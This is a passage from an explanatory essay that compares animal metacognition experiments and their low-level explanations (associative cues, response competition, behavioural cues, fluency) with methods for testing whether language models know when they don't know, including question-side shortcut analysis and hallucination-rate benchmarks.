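They then fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, and the average difference was 0.0013. The two models were mathematically the same and differed only in how their parameters were labelled, so a good fit could not favour either psychological explanation. They write that concluding from a fit that an animal learns by association is like concluding from an umbrella that it is raining, when the person carrying it may be avoiding the sun.

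This is a good answer to anyone who treats a fitted curve as proof of associative learning, as some editors and reviewers did, by Smith and colleagues' account. It works less well against Le Pelley's narrower point. According to Le Pelley, Couchman's team had argued that deferred feedback *ruled out* low-level learning. One working low-level model refutes that argument, even if no animal works that way. The equivalence also means that a peak of opt-outs in the middle of the scale is not evidence for metacognition.

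Memory tests such as Hampton's are better evidence against the explanation that monkeys simply avoid certain stimuli, because no image marks a hard trial. Some associative theorists respond that a weak memory is an internal stimulus, and that the monkey has learned to react to it. Smith and colleagues object that on this definition a person who says "I've forgotten" would also be showing stimulus control. Their objection is reasonable, but a monkey could respond to the dimness of a memory, as they describe, without representing it as a memory. Carruthers agrees with Smith's criticism of the associative accounts but still doubts that these animals represent their own mental states, which shows that one can reject simple conditioning and still prefer a first-order explanation.

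Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain how primates behave in these tests. They add that people may also use external cues to judge their own knowledge, so finding such a cue does not automatically rule out metacognition. For example, someone who says "I won't know this, it's about cricket" is relying on both the question's topic and a belief about what she knows.

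### Difficulty learned from text

A language model can pick up cues to difficulty without failing a question. Its training text includes exam guides that label problems as challenging, quiz books that sort questions by level, and histories that note when no records survive. People on forums readily name the capital of France, but they guess or apologise when asked how many people lived in a certain village in 1640. A model that reproduces these patterns will express doubt about the village whether or not its parameters hold the answer.

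Later training can add penalties closer to Natua's timeouts. If developers penalise wrong answers and give some credit for "I don't know", the model may learn to abstain on the kinds of question it used to get wrong. It could recognise these questions by topic, length or phrasing.

Even a crude cue can give a predictor a high score. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and 100 history questions, and gets 80 of the geography questions and 20 of the history questions right. A predictor that sees only the topic gives every geography question a high chance of success and every history question a low one. Its AUROC, which works like AUROC2 but applies to a predictor's scores, is the chance that it rates a random question the model got right above a random question the model got wrong, with ties counting as half. The chance that the first question is geography and the second is history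 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both come from the same topic, and so tie, is 0.32. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within either topic it is 0.5, no better than chance.

The same cue can produce a chosen-forced advantage. If the model skips all the history questions, it scores 80% on the questions it takes, compared with 50% when it has to answer everything. The 30-point gap disappears within each topic, which is why the earlier formula assumed trials of one fixed difficulty. Pooled results from a mixed set of questions are not enough to show that a model can tell what it knows.

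### Subtracting what the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose a way to measure how much such cues contribute. They study predictors that estimate, before a model answers a factual question, whether it will answer correctly. The main kind is a small neural network trained on the model's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. Seo and colleagues exclude the answer because a predictor with access to it could judge the question and answer as a piece of text.

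The hidden state contains two sorts of information. Question-side information, *Q*, would be the same for any model, such as the topic or whether the question is multiple-choice. Model-side information, *M*, is specific to the model, such as whether it has the fact in question. Let *A* be a predictor's score. Seo and colleagues assume that the two contributions approximately add up:

*A*(*Q*, *M*) ≈ *A*(*Q*) + *A*(*M*)

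so that

*A*(*M*) ≈ *A*(*Q*, *M*) − *A*(*Q*).

Training a predictor on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B gives *A*(*Q*, *M*). To estimate *A*(*Q*), the researchers pass each question through Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and train a second predictor on its output. This second predictor also predicts whether Llama, a much larger model than the encoder, will answer the question correctly, but it never receives Llama's hidden states, and the encoder is too small to hold many of the facts. The researchers call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), subtract it from *A*(*Q*, *M*), and treat the remainder as the model's self-awareness.

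Additivity is a strong assumption. The remainder of 6 points is the amount that model-side information adds once the predictor has the question, which Seo and colleagues call a marginal contribution. It cannot be the score that this information would achieve alone, because chance is already 50 on a 100-point AUROC scale. The two sources can also overlap. In the example above, suppose the model's confidence is high for every geography question and low for every history question. Confidence alone would have an AUROC of 0.80, but the subtraction would give zero because confidence adds nothing once the topic is known.

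Errors in the other direction are also possible. A small encoder may not detect that one poet is much more obscure than another, whereas Llama's hidden states might reflect the difference. Any accuracy this adds would count as self-awareness, even though obscurity is a fact about the question. The encoder contains no information about Llama, but the labels used to train the second predictor do, because they record which questions Llama got right. The AQE therefore measures roughly what an outsider could predict from the question and Llama's past results.

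### Three shortcuts and what remains without them

Seo and colleagues identify three main ways in which a dataset lets a predictor succeed from the question alone:

- **Broken labels.** A question may have several right answers when the dataset lists only one. If "physics" is the only accepted field for Daniel Bernoulli, a model that answers "mathematics" gets a mark for an error it didn't make. When such gaps cluster in certain domains, the predictor can learn the domains.
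- **Domain.** A model may be better at science than at history, as in the example above. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many domains.
- **Question type.** A guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time, and a guess at an open question almost never is. A predictor can gain accuracy just by expecting success whenever there are two options.

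Across six datasets, the AQE ran from about 67 to 83, where chance is 50. Seo and colleagues then split three of the datasets so that the predictor faced different domains in testing from those in training. For two of them, ParaRel and Explain, these are the AUROCs for predicting the success of Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | Domains in the test | Predictor using hidden states | AQE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
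| ParaRel | Same as in training | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel | New | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Explain (long answers) | Same as in training | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
| Explain (long answers) | New | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

On the ordinary version of ParaRel, a predictor with no access to Llama's internal states came within about six points of the hidden-state predictor's 88.76, so that high score is not by itself good evidence of self-knowledge. In new domains, the outside predictor lost most of its predictive power. The hidden-state predictor also got much worse, but it stayed well ahead. The pattern was similar for the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model on ParaRel, where the gap between the two predictors grew from 2.90 to 15.37 points.

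Seo and colleagues take the larger difference as a sign that predictors use model-side information more when the shortcuts are weaker. But a predictor that starts at 82.61 has much less room to improve than one that starts at 57.55. The hidden states of the 8B model closed about 35% of the gap to a perfect score from the higher starting point and 30% from the lower one. On Explain, new domains reduced both the difference and this share, which fell from about 50% to 17%. Seo and colleagues conclude that predictors based on hidden states generalise poorly to long answers.

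They also tested a simpler signal. They told Llama to answer in one word and computed a confidence score from the highest probabilities for the first token of the answer. This score reached 69.23 on ParaRel's usual domains, far below the hidden-state predictor, but 73.12 on new domains, where it beat the predictor. A single number can encode little about the topic, so the score could not gain as much from the shortcuts or lose as much without them.

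These results come from predictors that researchers trained, and a model might not use the same information when deciding whether to abstain. But they show how well a predictor can identify the hard questions in an ordinary benchmark from the questions alone. A study that reports an AUROC of 80 for a model's self-knowledge also needs to report the AUROC of a predictor that sees only the questions.

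### Questions labelled unanswerable

Some datasets test only whether a model can tell one kind of question from another. Zhangyue Yin and colleagues published SelfAware in 2023 to test whether models can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and they treated success as self-knowledge. The unanswerable questions include "What is a happy life?" and "Do you like to go to the mountains?"

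Seo and colleagues object that the correct label never depends on who is answering. The mountain question counts as unanswerable for a model with one billion parameters, a model with 70 billion, and a person, even a keen hiker who could answer it at once. A subject can therefore get a perfect score by noticing that a question is philosophical or asks for an opinion, which Seo and colleagues class as reading comprehension. The same subject might not know which ordinary factual questions it would get wrong.

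Recognising such questions is still useful because it makes a model less likely to invent an answer. But a test of self-knowledge needs questions for which the right response differs between models. If one model can recall the date of a minor battle and another can't, the first should answer and the second should abstain, even though the question is the same.

### Which animal controls work for language models

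Deferred feedback has no close equivalent for language models. Most tests already give them no feedback between questions. The relevant feedback came during training, when developers may have rewarded the model for abstaining on particular kinds of question, and an outside researcher usually cannot find out which kinds.

Experimenters can make known cues uninformative, as Hampton did by repeatedly using the same images. They can also compare questions with the same topic, format and length, or remove yes-or-no questions. When Seo and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions from the Mintaka dataset, the AQE fell only from 66.67 to 64.06, and separating the domains as well brought it to 61.62, so some unidentified cues evidently remained. In experiments such as the Delegate Game, where a model can hand questions to a partner, researchers control for surface features statistically. A stricter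 test is to check whether other language models can predict the first model's success equally well.

A harder test would use questions with misleading cues: those that seem hard but that the model reliably gets right, and those that seem easy but that it gets wrong. An outside predictor like the one behind the AQE could help find them, since they are the questions where its predictions fail. A model that relies on the same features would abstain on the questions that only seem hard and answer the ones that only seem easy. The researcher would have to ask each question several times and check the answer key, because the selection would also pick up lucky guesses and faulty labels.

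Language models can also be tested for transfer to new tasks, but their success is weaker evidence of metacognition. A monkey that moves from pixel densities to ellipses has had no timeouts for ellipses, but a language model that moves from history questions to chemistry questions has already processed a great deal of text about which parts of chemistry people find difficult. It may be using that knowledge if it abstains sensibly. In the ParaRel test, the new domains were new to the predictor, but Llama's training data probably covered most of them. A failure to transfer is more informative than a success, because it suggests that the earlier success depended on features of one dataset.

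To rule out the wording of questions as the reason a model abstains, a researcher could teach two copies of the model different sets of invented facts, written in the same style, and then ask both copies about both sets. If each copy answered questions about its own facts and abstained on the other's, the wording could not explain the difference, since both had received the same questions. But a copy might still abstain on the unfamiliar facts simply because no answer was more probable than "I don't know".

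## Competition between answering and opting out

A subject can also decline a question because no answer is strong enough to beat the option of declining. Researchers call this response competition, and it doesn't require any feature that marks the question as hard. A quiz contestant asked for the capital of Burkina Faso may say "pass" because no other word comes to mind, without first considering whether she knows the answer.

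### The response-strength model

J. David Smith, Michael Beran, Justin Couchman and Mariana Coutinho turned this idea into a formal model in *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008). Their model has four parts:

1. A stimulus produces an internal impression, which varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same.
2. Each ordinary response is strongest at the end of the scale where the animal learned it, and its strength decays exponentially with distance from that end.
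3. Opting out has the same, fairly low strength for every stimulus. Past rewards for opting out are enough to create it.
4. The strongest response wins.

The toy animal in the last section also had a constant opt-out strength, but its impressions were exact, so at any given density it either always answered or always opted out. It therefore could not show a chosen-forced advantage among boxes of the same density. Variable impressions make such an advantage possible.

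To see how, suppose a rat classifies sounds by length on a scale from 0 to 80, where anything above 40 counts as long. These numbers are only an illustration. If the impression is *s*, let the strength of "short" be *e*^(−0.03*s*) and the strength of "long" be *e*^(−0.03(80 − *s*)), and let opting out have a constant strength of 0.41. "Short" then wins when the impression is below about 30, "long" wins above about 50, and the rat opts out in between. When it can't opt out, it answers "long" for any impression above 40. If impressions vary around the true length with a standard deviation of 10, the results are as follows:

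| True length | Opts out | Accuracy when it chooses to answer | Forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 (easy) | 7% | almost 100% | 99% |
| 55 | 30% | 99% | 93% |
| 45 (hard) | 62% | 82% | 69% |

The rat meets both standard criteria, because it opts out more as the task gets harder and its chosen-forced advantage grows from less than one point to 13. This happens because when a sound of length 45 misleads the rat, it usually does so by a small margin. Nearly four-fifths of the misleading impressions fall between 30 and 40, where both answers are weak and opting out is the strongest response. Opting out also removes some correct answers, but a smaller share, about 55%. The rat only compares three strengths, and none of them represents its chance of being wrong.

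Crystal and Foote contrast this mechanism with the one in the last section, in which an animal learns to opt out in response to particular stimuli. Such an animal's tendency to opt out would be highest for middling sounds. In the response-strength model, the tendency is the same for all sounds, and opt-outs peak at middling sounds only because the other responses are weak there.

The difference matters for transfer tests, which check whether an animal opts out sensibly when the stimuli change. New stimuli remove any learned link between the old stimuli and opting out, but a flat tendency to opt out can carry over. Suppose a monkey has learned to sort lines into short and long without an opt-out response, and has used the opt-out response in another task. When the experimenter combines the two, the monkey will opt out mostly on lines of middling length, because its tendencies to answer "short"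 and "long" are weakest there. If it has had no training with lines, both tendencies will be weak at every length, and the model predicts that it will opt out almost regardless of length. Selective opt-outs in a task with no training would therefore be harder to explain.

### Where the opt-out response gets its strength

The model requires something to keep the opt-out response attractive, and in many experiments that is food. Michael Beran's monkeys, which judged numbers of dots, got no food for opting out. Crystal and Foote argue that earlier rewards could have had the same effect, because the monkeys had earned food in previous training for moving the joystick down, and the opt-out symbol was at the bottom of the screen.

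Opting out also saved time. Crystal and Foote simulated the dots task with its actual payoffs: one pellet for a correct answer, a 20-second timeout for an error, and neither for opting out. They varied the constant strength of opting out from 0 to 1 and found that food per minute peaked at one value. Smith and colleagues had objected that opting out brings food sooner only for an animal that already skips the right trials. The simulation weakens this objection because the monkey only needs to settle on a suitable overall strength for opting out, and competition between responses then makes the skipping selective.

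The model fits some results less well. In the experiment with deferred and rearranged feedback, one monkey's opt-outs were shifted towards the sparse end of the scale. Crystal and Foote can explain this with a bias in how the monkey judged density, but they concede that the model needs an extra parameter to match the exact position of the peak in opt-outs.

Crystal and Foote also maintain, in their reply to the other researchers in the debate, that the flat-strength account has no high-level version. This is doubtful, because a rat that felt unsure whenever its impression was between 30 and 50, and opted out for that reason, would make exactly the same choices as the rat in the illustration. The two models of Murph's choices were equivalent in the same way.

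### From sounds to memories

Crystal and Foote apply the model to Hampton's monkeys by replacing distance along a scale with the decay of a memory. Seeing a picture leaves a trace that fades during the delay, and the tendency to pick that picture fades with it. The tendency to decline stays constant, so after a long enough delay it is the stronger of the two. If traces also vary in strength after the same delay, the monkey will tend to take the test when its trace is strong, which produces a chosen-forced advantage.

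The same reasoning applies to the trials on which Hampton showed no sample. The most recent trace would be from the previous trial and would have had a long time to fade, so the monkey would decline.

Crystal and Foote argue that responding to one's own memory is not necessarily metacognitive. If using a memory trace were enough, picking the right picture would count as metacognition.

However, Hampton's monkeys made their choice before the test pictures appeared, so they had no picture to touch yet. Subias and colleagues treat this order as a control for response competition, along with designs in which the animal answers first and then bets on its answer. In both cases, the confidence response doesn't compete directly with an answer. Apes, macaques and capuchins have performed well in such designs.

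Crystal and Foote's extension can account for this control only if we also assume that the strength of the memory affects the monkey's tendency to press the symbol for "take the test", perhaps because pressing it when the memory was strong has usually led to a peanut. In that case, the monkey has learned to use the strength of its memory to choose between two symbols, which involves more than competition between the available answers.

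Neither version of the competition account explains both the pigeon and the monkey results. Direct competition explains why Inman and Shettleworth's pigeons failed to use the escape option when it came before the test stimuli, since the responses compete only when they are available together. But it doesn't explain why Hampton's monkeys succeeded. The extended version explains the monkeys' success, but it implies that pigeons should have been able to learn the same thing, since they also have fading memories and got food for escaping. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that pigeons are very good at learning by association, so they would have found a usable association if the task had offered one.

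Researchers can also test for competition by changing the reward. Subias and colleagues describe a task in which food is hidden in one of several opaque tubes, and the animal can bend down and look before choosing. If animals look only because their urge to choose is weak, a better reward should strengthen that urge and make them look less. Apes and macaques did not look less. In one experiment, apes that already knew the food's location looked more often when the food was better. Subias and colleagues caution that these apes may simply have enjoyed looking at the food.

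### The same competition in a language model

In animals, response strengths are hypothetical quantities that researchers infer from behaviour. A language model really does give each possible next token a score, and the softmax makes the scores compete. If a model can answer a multiple-choice question with one of four letters or with "pass", and we ignore all other tokens, its chance of passing is

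*P*(pass) = *e*^*b* / (*e*^*b* + Σ *e*^*z*),

where *b* is the logit for "pass" and the sum runs over the logits *z* of the four answers.

In an example with invented numbers, *b* is 4 for every question. On an easy question, the answers have logits of 6, 1, 1 and 1, and the chance of passing is about 0.12. On a hard question, they have logits of 3, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6, and the chance of passing is about 0.46. The model passes nearly four times as often on the hard question, even though *b* is the same.

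Suppose the top option is correct on both questions. When the model has to answer, it is right 98% of the time on the easy question and 31% on the hard one, an average of about 64%. When it can pass, 72% of the answers it gives are right, assuming equal numbers of easy and hard questions. Its accuracy on each question when it answers stays the same, because the "pass" option lowers the probability of all four answers by the same proportion. The eight-point gain comes entirely from a change in the mix of questions answered, since the model answers 88% of the easy ones and 54% of the hard ones.

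The rat had an advantage even among sounds of the same length because its impression varied from trial to trial. A language model computes essentially the same logits each time it reads the same prompt, so a researcher looking for an equivalent advantage has to compare different questions that look equally hard to an observer but have different answer logits.

The constant *b* is the least realistic part of the example. The network computes the logit for "pass" from the same final hidden state as the other logits, so the pass logit can change with every word of the prompt. A constant is a reasonable approximation if the instructions, the format and the name of the option stay the same, the questions are similar, and the tendency to pass comes mainly from the instructions. The approximation is poor if training has taught the model to raise the pass logit for obscure people or medical questions.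 It also misses much of what happens when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the decision to pass may then develop over hundreds of tokens.

Suppose the pass logit is 3 on the easy question and 5 on the hard one. Accuracy on the questions the model chooses to answer then rises from 72% to about 82%. The model's tendency to pass now depends on the question, but we can't determine why from the higher accuracy alone. The model could be using an internal signal about its own knowledge, or it could have learned that questions worded like the hard one are difficult.

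A researcher with access to the logits can check whether the logit for "pass" rises on questions the model would get wrong. The researcher needs to compare it with a reference, such as the logits of tokens unrelated to the answer, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Changing the number of options would also help separate the two explanations. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and gives every option a logit of 3, with *b* still at 4. It passes 58% of the time with two options but only 40% with four, because four weak answers together take more probability from "pass". A guess among four is right only half as often as a guess between two, so a model that estimated its chance of success would pass more often with four options. The extra options could change the other logits as well, so a real experiment would need to measure them. Another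 approach is the decision-only variant of the opt-out test, which removes the answer tokens from the competition.

### Bias and selectivity

How often a model passes depends on its bias, which is its general readiness to pass, and its selectivity, which is how much more readily it passes on questions it would get wrong than on those it would get right. In the illustration, *b* sets the bias. The table shows the results for the same two questions, in equal numbers, as *b* changes. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and passes combined.

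| Pass logit *b* | Passes on the easy question | Passes on the hard question | Accuracy when it answers | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 66% | 84% |
| 4 | 12% | 46% | 72% | 41% |
| 6 | 50% | 86% | 84% | 7% |

The answer logits are the same in every row, so the model's knowledge doesn't change. A stronger bias toward passing is enough to take the model from guessing on most of the questions it fails to guessing on very few. Its accuracy when it answers also improves, so a larger chosen-forced advantage can come from bias as well as from better selection.

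The last column is a measure that companies now publish. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions that models may decline to answer, reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Leading models differed widely on this measure in autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

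Gemini's lower hallucination rate does not by itself show that it has a much better sense of what it doesn't know. A model that would get half of all questions right if it had to answer, but passes on 95% of them at random, has a hallucination rate below 3% and no selectivity. On the Artificial Analysis benchmark, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had the highest net score, 67. This score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so about 12% of its responses must have been wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate was much higher than LFM3-1.7B's.

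A hallucination rate is more informative alongside accuracy. If a model gets 60% of all questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%, about 97% of the answers it gives are correct. Either the model tends to pass on questions it would get wrong, or it would have got nearly everything right and passed for no good reason. Forcing it to answer the questions it passed on would show which is true. But even clear evidence of selectivity wouldn't show whether the model monitors its knowledge, recognises difficult topics, or passes when its answers are weak.

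*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* compares GPT-4 with people on general-knowledge questions, in a design based on Smith's opt-out tests. The questions came in open-ended, two-choice and four-choice versions, which changes the chance of guessing correctly. The paper scores confidence with several measures meant to be unaffected by a general tendency towards high or low confidence. These measures are better than a raw pass rate for comparing two subjects, but like other sensitivity scores, they can't distinguish monitoring from response competition.

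### Morgan's canon and the burden of proof

When two explanations predict the same behaviour, researchers on animals often appeal to a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Morgan's canon tells them not to attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Crystal and Foote use it to place the burden of proof on those who claim to have found metacognition. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

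1. Metacognition requires a secondary representation that operates on a primary one. A low-level explanation requires only the primary one.
2. If a lower process can account for a behaviour, we should not attribute the behaviour to a higher process.
3. The response-strength model uses only primary representations.
4. The model reproduces the results of the existing experiments.
5. These results therefore do not justify attributing metacognition to the animals, unless there is independent evidence that the model cannot explain.

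The conclusion is about what researchers can justifiably claim. It doesn't imply that the animals lack metacognition, and Crystal and Foote hoped that researchers would devise better tests.

The second premise is Morgan's canon, which is hard to defend as a general law. Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true, and people disagree about what "lower" means. The canon favors the response-strength model if "lower" means fewer mental processes, but it might not if "lower" means fewer evolutionary changes. Rhesus monkeys and people performed almost identically in the same-different task, and one mechanism inherited from a common ancestor might require fewer changes than two separate mechanisms that happen to produce the same curve.

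Smith and colleagues accept that low-level explanations should be considered first, but only while an animal's choices follow the stimuli and rewards. They also argue that the level of the task matters. If an animal were unsure whether a proof of God's existence was circular, nobody would call its uncertainty a reaction to a stimulus. Crystal and Foote reply that opting out of a sophisticated task doesn't need a sophisticated explanation. This seems right, since a student who has thought hard about a proof may still leave the question blank simply because no verdict seems compelling.

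Another reply is that low-level explanations may not be simpler overall, because different experiments require different ones. One explains the dolphin's behavior by unpleasant tones, and another explains the behavior of Beran's monkeys by past rewards for pulling a joystick down. Explaining the monkey with rearranged feedback requires an extra bias, and explaining the memory tests requires fading memory traces that also control the choice between two symbols. A single capacity for monitoring uncertainty might explain all of these results with fewer assumptions.

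Crystal and Foote partly agree. If low-level models could explain five tasks but two new tasks required metacognition, Crystal and Foote would reinterpret all seven as metacognitive, because it would no longer be simpler to explain the first five separately. They deny that anyone has yet found two such new tasks.

This reply also understates how much the response-strength model unifies. In tasks with sounds, dots and memories, the model assumes that the tendency to answer weakens while the tendency to opt out stays at a constant strength, though its assumptions about where those strengths come from differ between tasks. The metacognitive account also needs extra assumptions to explain why only one of two monkeys coped with rearranged feedback, and why capuchins bet sensibly on their answers in one experiment but hardly ever opted out in another. A fair comparison would count the assumptions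 on both sides, but there is no agreed way to count them.

Smith and colleagues add that the same models could describe any opt-out by a person, yet nobody applies Morgan's canon to people. But people can also describe their uncertainty in words, which gives researchers the kind of independent evidence that Crystal and Foote ask for. Such evidence is much weaker for language models because they learned to talk from human text.

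### Does the canon apply to language models?

In a later version of the canon, Morgan ranked mental processes by their place in evolution and development. Language models have no place on that scale. When explaining animal behavior, researchers often give priority to associative learning because nearly all vertebrates have it, so they can safely assume a new species does too. They can't make the same assumption about every simple process in a language model, and a process that is simple for an animal may not be simple for a network.

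A narrower version of the rule applies well to language models. If we know that a system has a mechanism that could produce a behaviour, we should check how much of the behaviour that mechanism explains before proposing another. When "pass" and the possible answers are alternatives for the same next token, they certainly compete. In this respect, response competition deserves more initial weight as an explanation for language models than for monkeys, whose response strengths are conjectural.

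This doesn't support the broader claim that a language model can't monitor anything because it only predicts the next token. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that a simple training goal can produce a complicated system. By the same reasoning, they joke, people would be "just next-child producers" because evolution selects for reproduction. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model may have acquired a mental capacity by learning to predict text, so an explanation based on its training and one based on that capacity can both be true. It also objects that explanations based on training often account for behaviour only in retrospect. This objection applies less to response competition, which makes predictions that could fail, such as how adding answer options changes the model's responses.

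Hussain and colleagues also consider the view that claims about thinking machines should require very strong evidence, because people readily see thought in simple programs. They counter that people also tend to regard human thinking as too special to exist anywhere else. They recommend that researchers specify which capacity they mean and what would count as evidence for it.

Comparative psychologists have both overestimated and underestimated animals' abilities. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes an example of each. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues. In other tests, dogs seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects because the container used to move the object distracted them. Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For instance,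 some errors with large numbers come from the way a model's tokens divide up the digits.

A model might likewise have a good internal signal of whether it knows an answer and still rarely opt out, because its developers trained it to be helpful. In the terms of the earlier table, its *b* would be very low. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, describe two relevant biases. One is to overlook such obstacles and conclude that the model lacks the underlying ability. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem merely because people solve it differently. If a model did monitor its knowledge, it might use a method unlike any human feeling of doubt, and that difference alone would not show that it wasn't monitoring.

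They recommend combining behavioural tests with studies of the mechanism. This makes a default rule much less important for a model whose weights are public than for animals. A researcher can lower the logit for "pass" by a fixed amount on every question, which changes only the bias, and see which opt-outs remain. The researcher can also look for an internal signal that predicts errors, alter it without changing the answer logits, and see whether the model passes more or less often. If the rate changes, competition from weak answers can't be the whole explanation.

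## Cues from the system's own behaviour and fluency

A student who has stared at an exam question for five minutes can infer that she is struggling with it, and so can anyone watching her. Animals may use similar evidence. The dolphin Natua slowed and wavered in front of the paddles on hard trials, so it could have learned to press the third paddle in response to its own wavering, as it would to any other stimulus, without learning which tones were difficult.

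### Public and private mechanisms

Hampton lists this among four classes of mechanism that could lead an animal to decline the right trials:

| Class | What guides the decision to decline | How an experimenter can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cues | Features of the stimulus or the test, such as pitch or a long delay | Change these features and see whether the animal still declines the right trials |
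| Behavioural cues | The animal's own hesitation or wavering | Make the animal decide before it sees the test |
| Response competition | The weakness of the other responses | Offer the decline option before or after the test, not during it |
| Introspection | Private access to a cognitive state, such as a weak memory | No direct way; researchers infer introspection by excluding the other classes |

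Hampton calls introspection a private mechanism and the other three public. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you try to recall it, and only you have direct access to the result. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your training and from what six-year-olds tend to ask, and your friend could judge this about as well as you.

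By these standards, all four mechanisms could explain the dolphin's behaviour. Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared, so they could not waver between them. He allows one exception, that a monkey might recognise from its posture or arousal that it had been inattentive and decline the test for that reason. But the monkeys also declined when there was no sample, so this explanation works only if seeing a sample made them attentive. He tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation.

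The monkeys that bet tokens on their answers are harder to explain in first-order terms. They bet after answering, which rules out response competition but gives them time to register how slow they were. Slow answers tended to be wrong, and the monkeys tended to bet little on them. They also bet sensibly when they moved from perceptual tests to a memory test, but response time could still be the cue, because slow answers probably tend to be wrong in both.

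### Hesitation and wavering

People who take longer to answer tend to report lower confidence. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (Allritz, McEwen and Call, 2021) cites an analysis of 4,089 people that found an average correlation of −0.24 between response time and confidence. In another experiment, people felt more strongly that they had almost made a mistake after responding slowly, and this link was stronger when the muscles of the wrong hand had briefly tensed.

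Allritz and colleagues looked for comparable behaviour in three chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. The chimpanzees learned to touch five pictures in a fixed order. Some test trials showed only two of the five, and the chimpanzee had to touch the earlier one first. These choices are harder when the two pictures are close together in the order or come late in it. The researchers counted how often a chimpanzee's hand hovered over a picture or changed direction before the first touch.

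The chimpanzees wavered on 227 of 690 trials. All three wavered more on the harder pairs, even though they seldom chose wrongly. However, they had no way to decline a trial, so the experiment shows that wavering could serve as a cue to difficulty, not that the animals used it. Allritz and colleagues suggest checking whether an animal that has hesitated is more likely to opt out if it also wavered. Older studies contain hints of this. Natua often wavered just before using the third paddle, and the macaque Murph wobbled his joystick more on trials he then declined.

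A cue can also be available without being used. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2022), four macaques chose between two pictures and then had to keep a hand on the chosen one. A correct choice was rewarded after an unpredictable wait, and a monkey could give up at any time. The researchers used how long it was willing to wait as a measure of its confidence. The monkeys waited longer after correct choices, but their waiting time was not correlated with their response time. Slower answers were somewhat less accurate, so response time was a usable cue that the monkeys apparently ignored. It was a weak cue, though, as its correlation with accuracy was only −0.08 in the perceptual task and −0.18 in a memory task.

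In two of the monkeys, the researchers also disrupted area 46d, part of the prefrontal cortex, with a single magnetic pulse. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared did not change accuracy, but waiting time no longer differed between right and wrong choices. The monkeys now tended to wait less after slower answers, with a correlation of −0.195 between waiting time and response time. Neither sham stimulation nor a pulse after the choice produced a significant correlation.

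Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys fell back on response time when they could no longer introspect. This is possible, but a correlation of −0.195 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in waiting time, and the pulse could have affected both measures without making one a cue for the other. The results are stronger evidence that response time does not explain the monkeys' ordinary wagers, though they don't exclude other behavioural cues, such as wavering.

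### A metacognitive illusion

Fluency, or how easily someone processes something, is a subtler cue. In 2008, Matthew Rhodes and Alan Castel found that people thought they had learned words in large type better than words in small type, although they recalled both equally well. Psychologists call this a metacognitive illusion.

Stephen Ferrigno, Nate Kornell and Jessica Cantlon reported a similar illusion in rhesus monkeys in 2017. The monkeys saw a picture, later had to pick it out from others, and bet on their accuracy either before or after the test. Varying how easy the pictures were to see affected the monkeys' bets even when it did not affect their accuracy.

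Errors in confidence can reveal more about where it comes from than correct judgments can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey is right on 75% of trials whether the picture is clear or faint, but bets high 70% of the time when it is clear and 50% when it is faint. If its bets depended only on the memory that determines its choice, the two betting rates should be about the same, so the 20-point gap must come from something else. In an ordinary test, clear pictures might also be easier to remember, and a monkey that bet on clarity would look just like one that bet on memory.

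The illusion counts against the view that bets reflect only memory strength, though clear pictures might leave stronger memories without visibly improving accuracy, particularly if the monkey already gets nearly everything right. The illusion also doesn't establish that the monkeys monitor fluency. Clarity is a feature of the picture, so a monkey may bet high because high bets on clear pictures have been rewarded in the past, rather than because it finds them easy to process.

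Monkeys seem to base their confidence judgments on more than one source of information. Hampton (2019) notes that these judgments improve their accuracy more when the test is already in view than when they have to decide beforehand. He suggests that seeing the test gives them more information about its difficulty.

The nearest equivalent of fluency in a language model is the probability of the text it produces. Cacioli notes that this probability reflects more than the quality of the answer. A model may give "1867" a much higher probability than "eighteen hundred and sixty-seven", although the answer is the same. If its stated confidence were also higher for the numeral, that would be an illusion like the one with large type.

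### Reasoning as a record of hesitation

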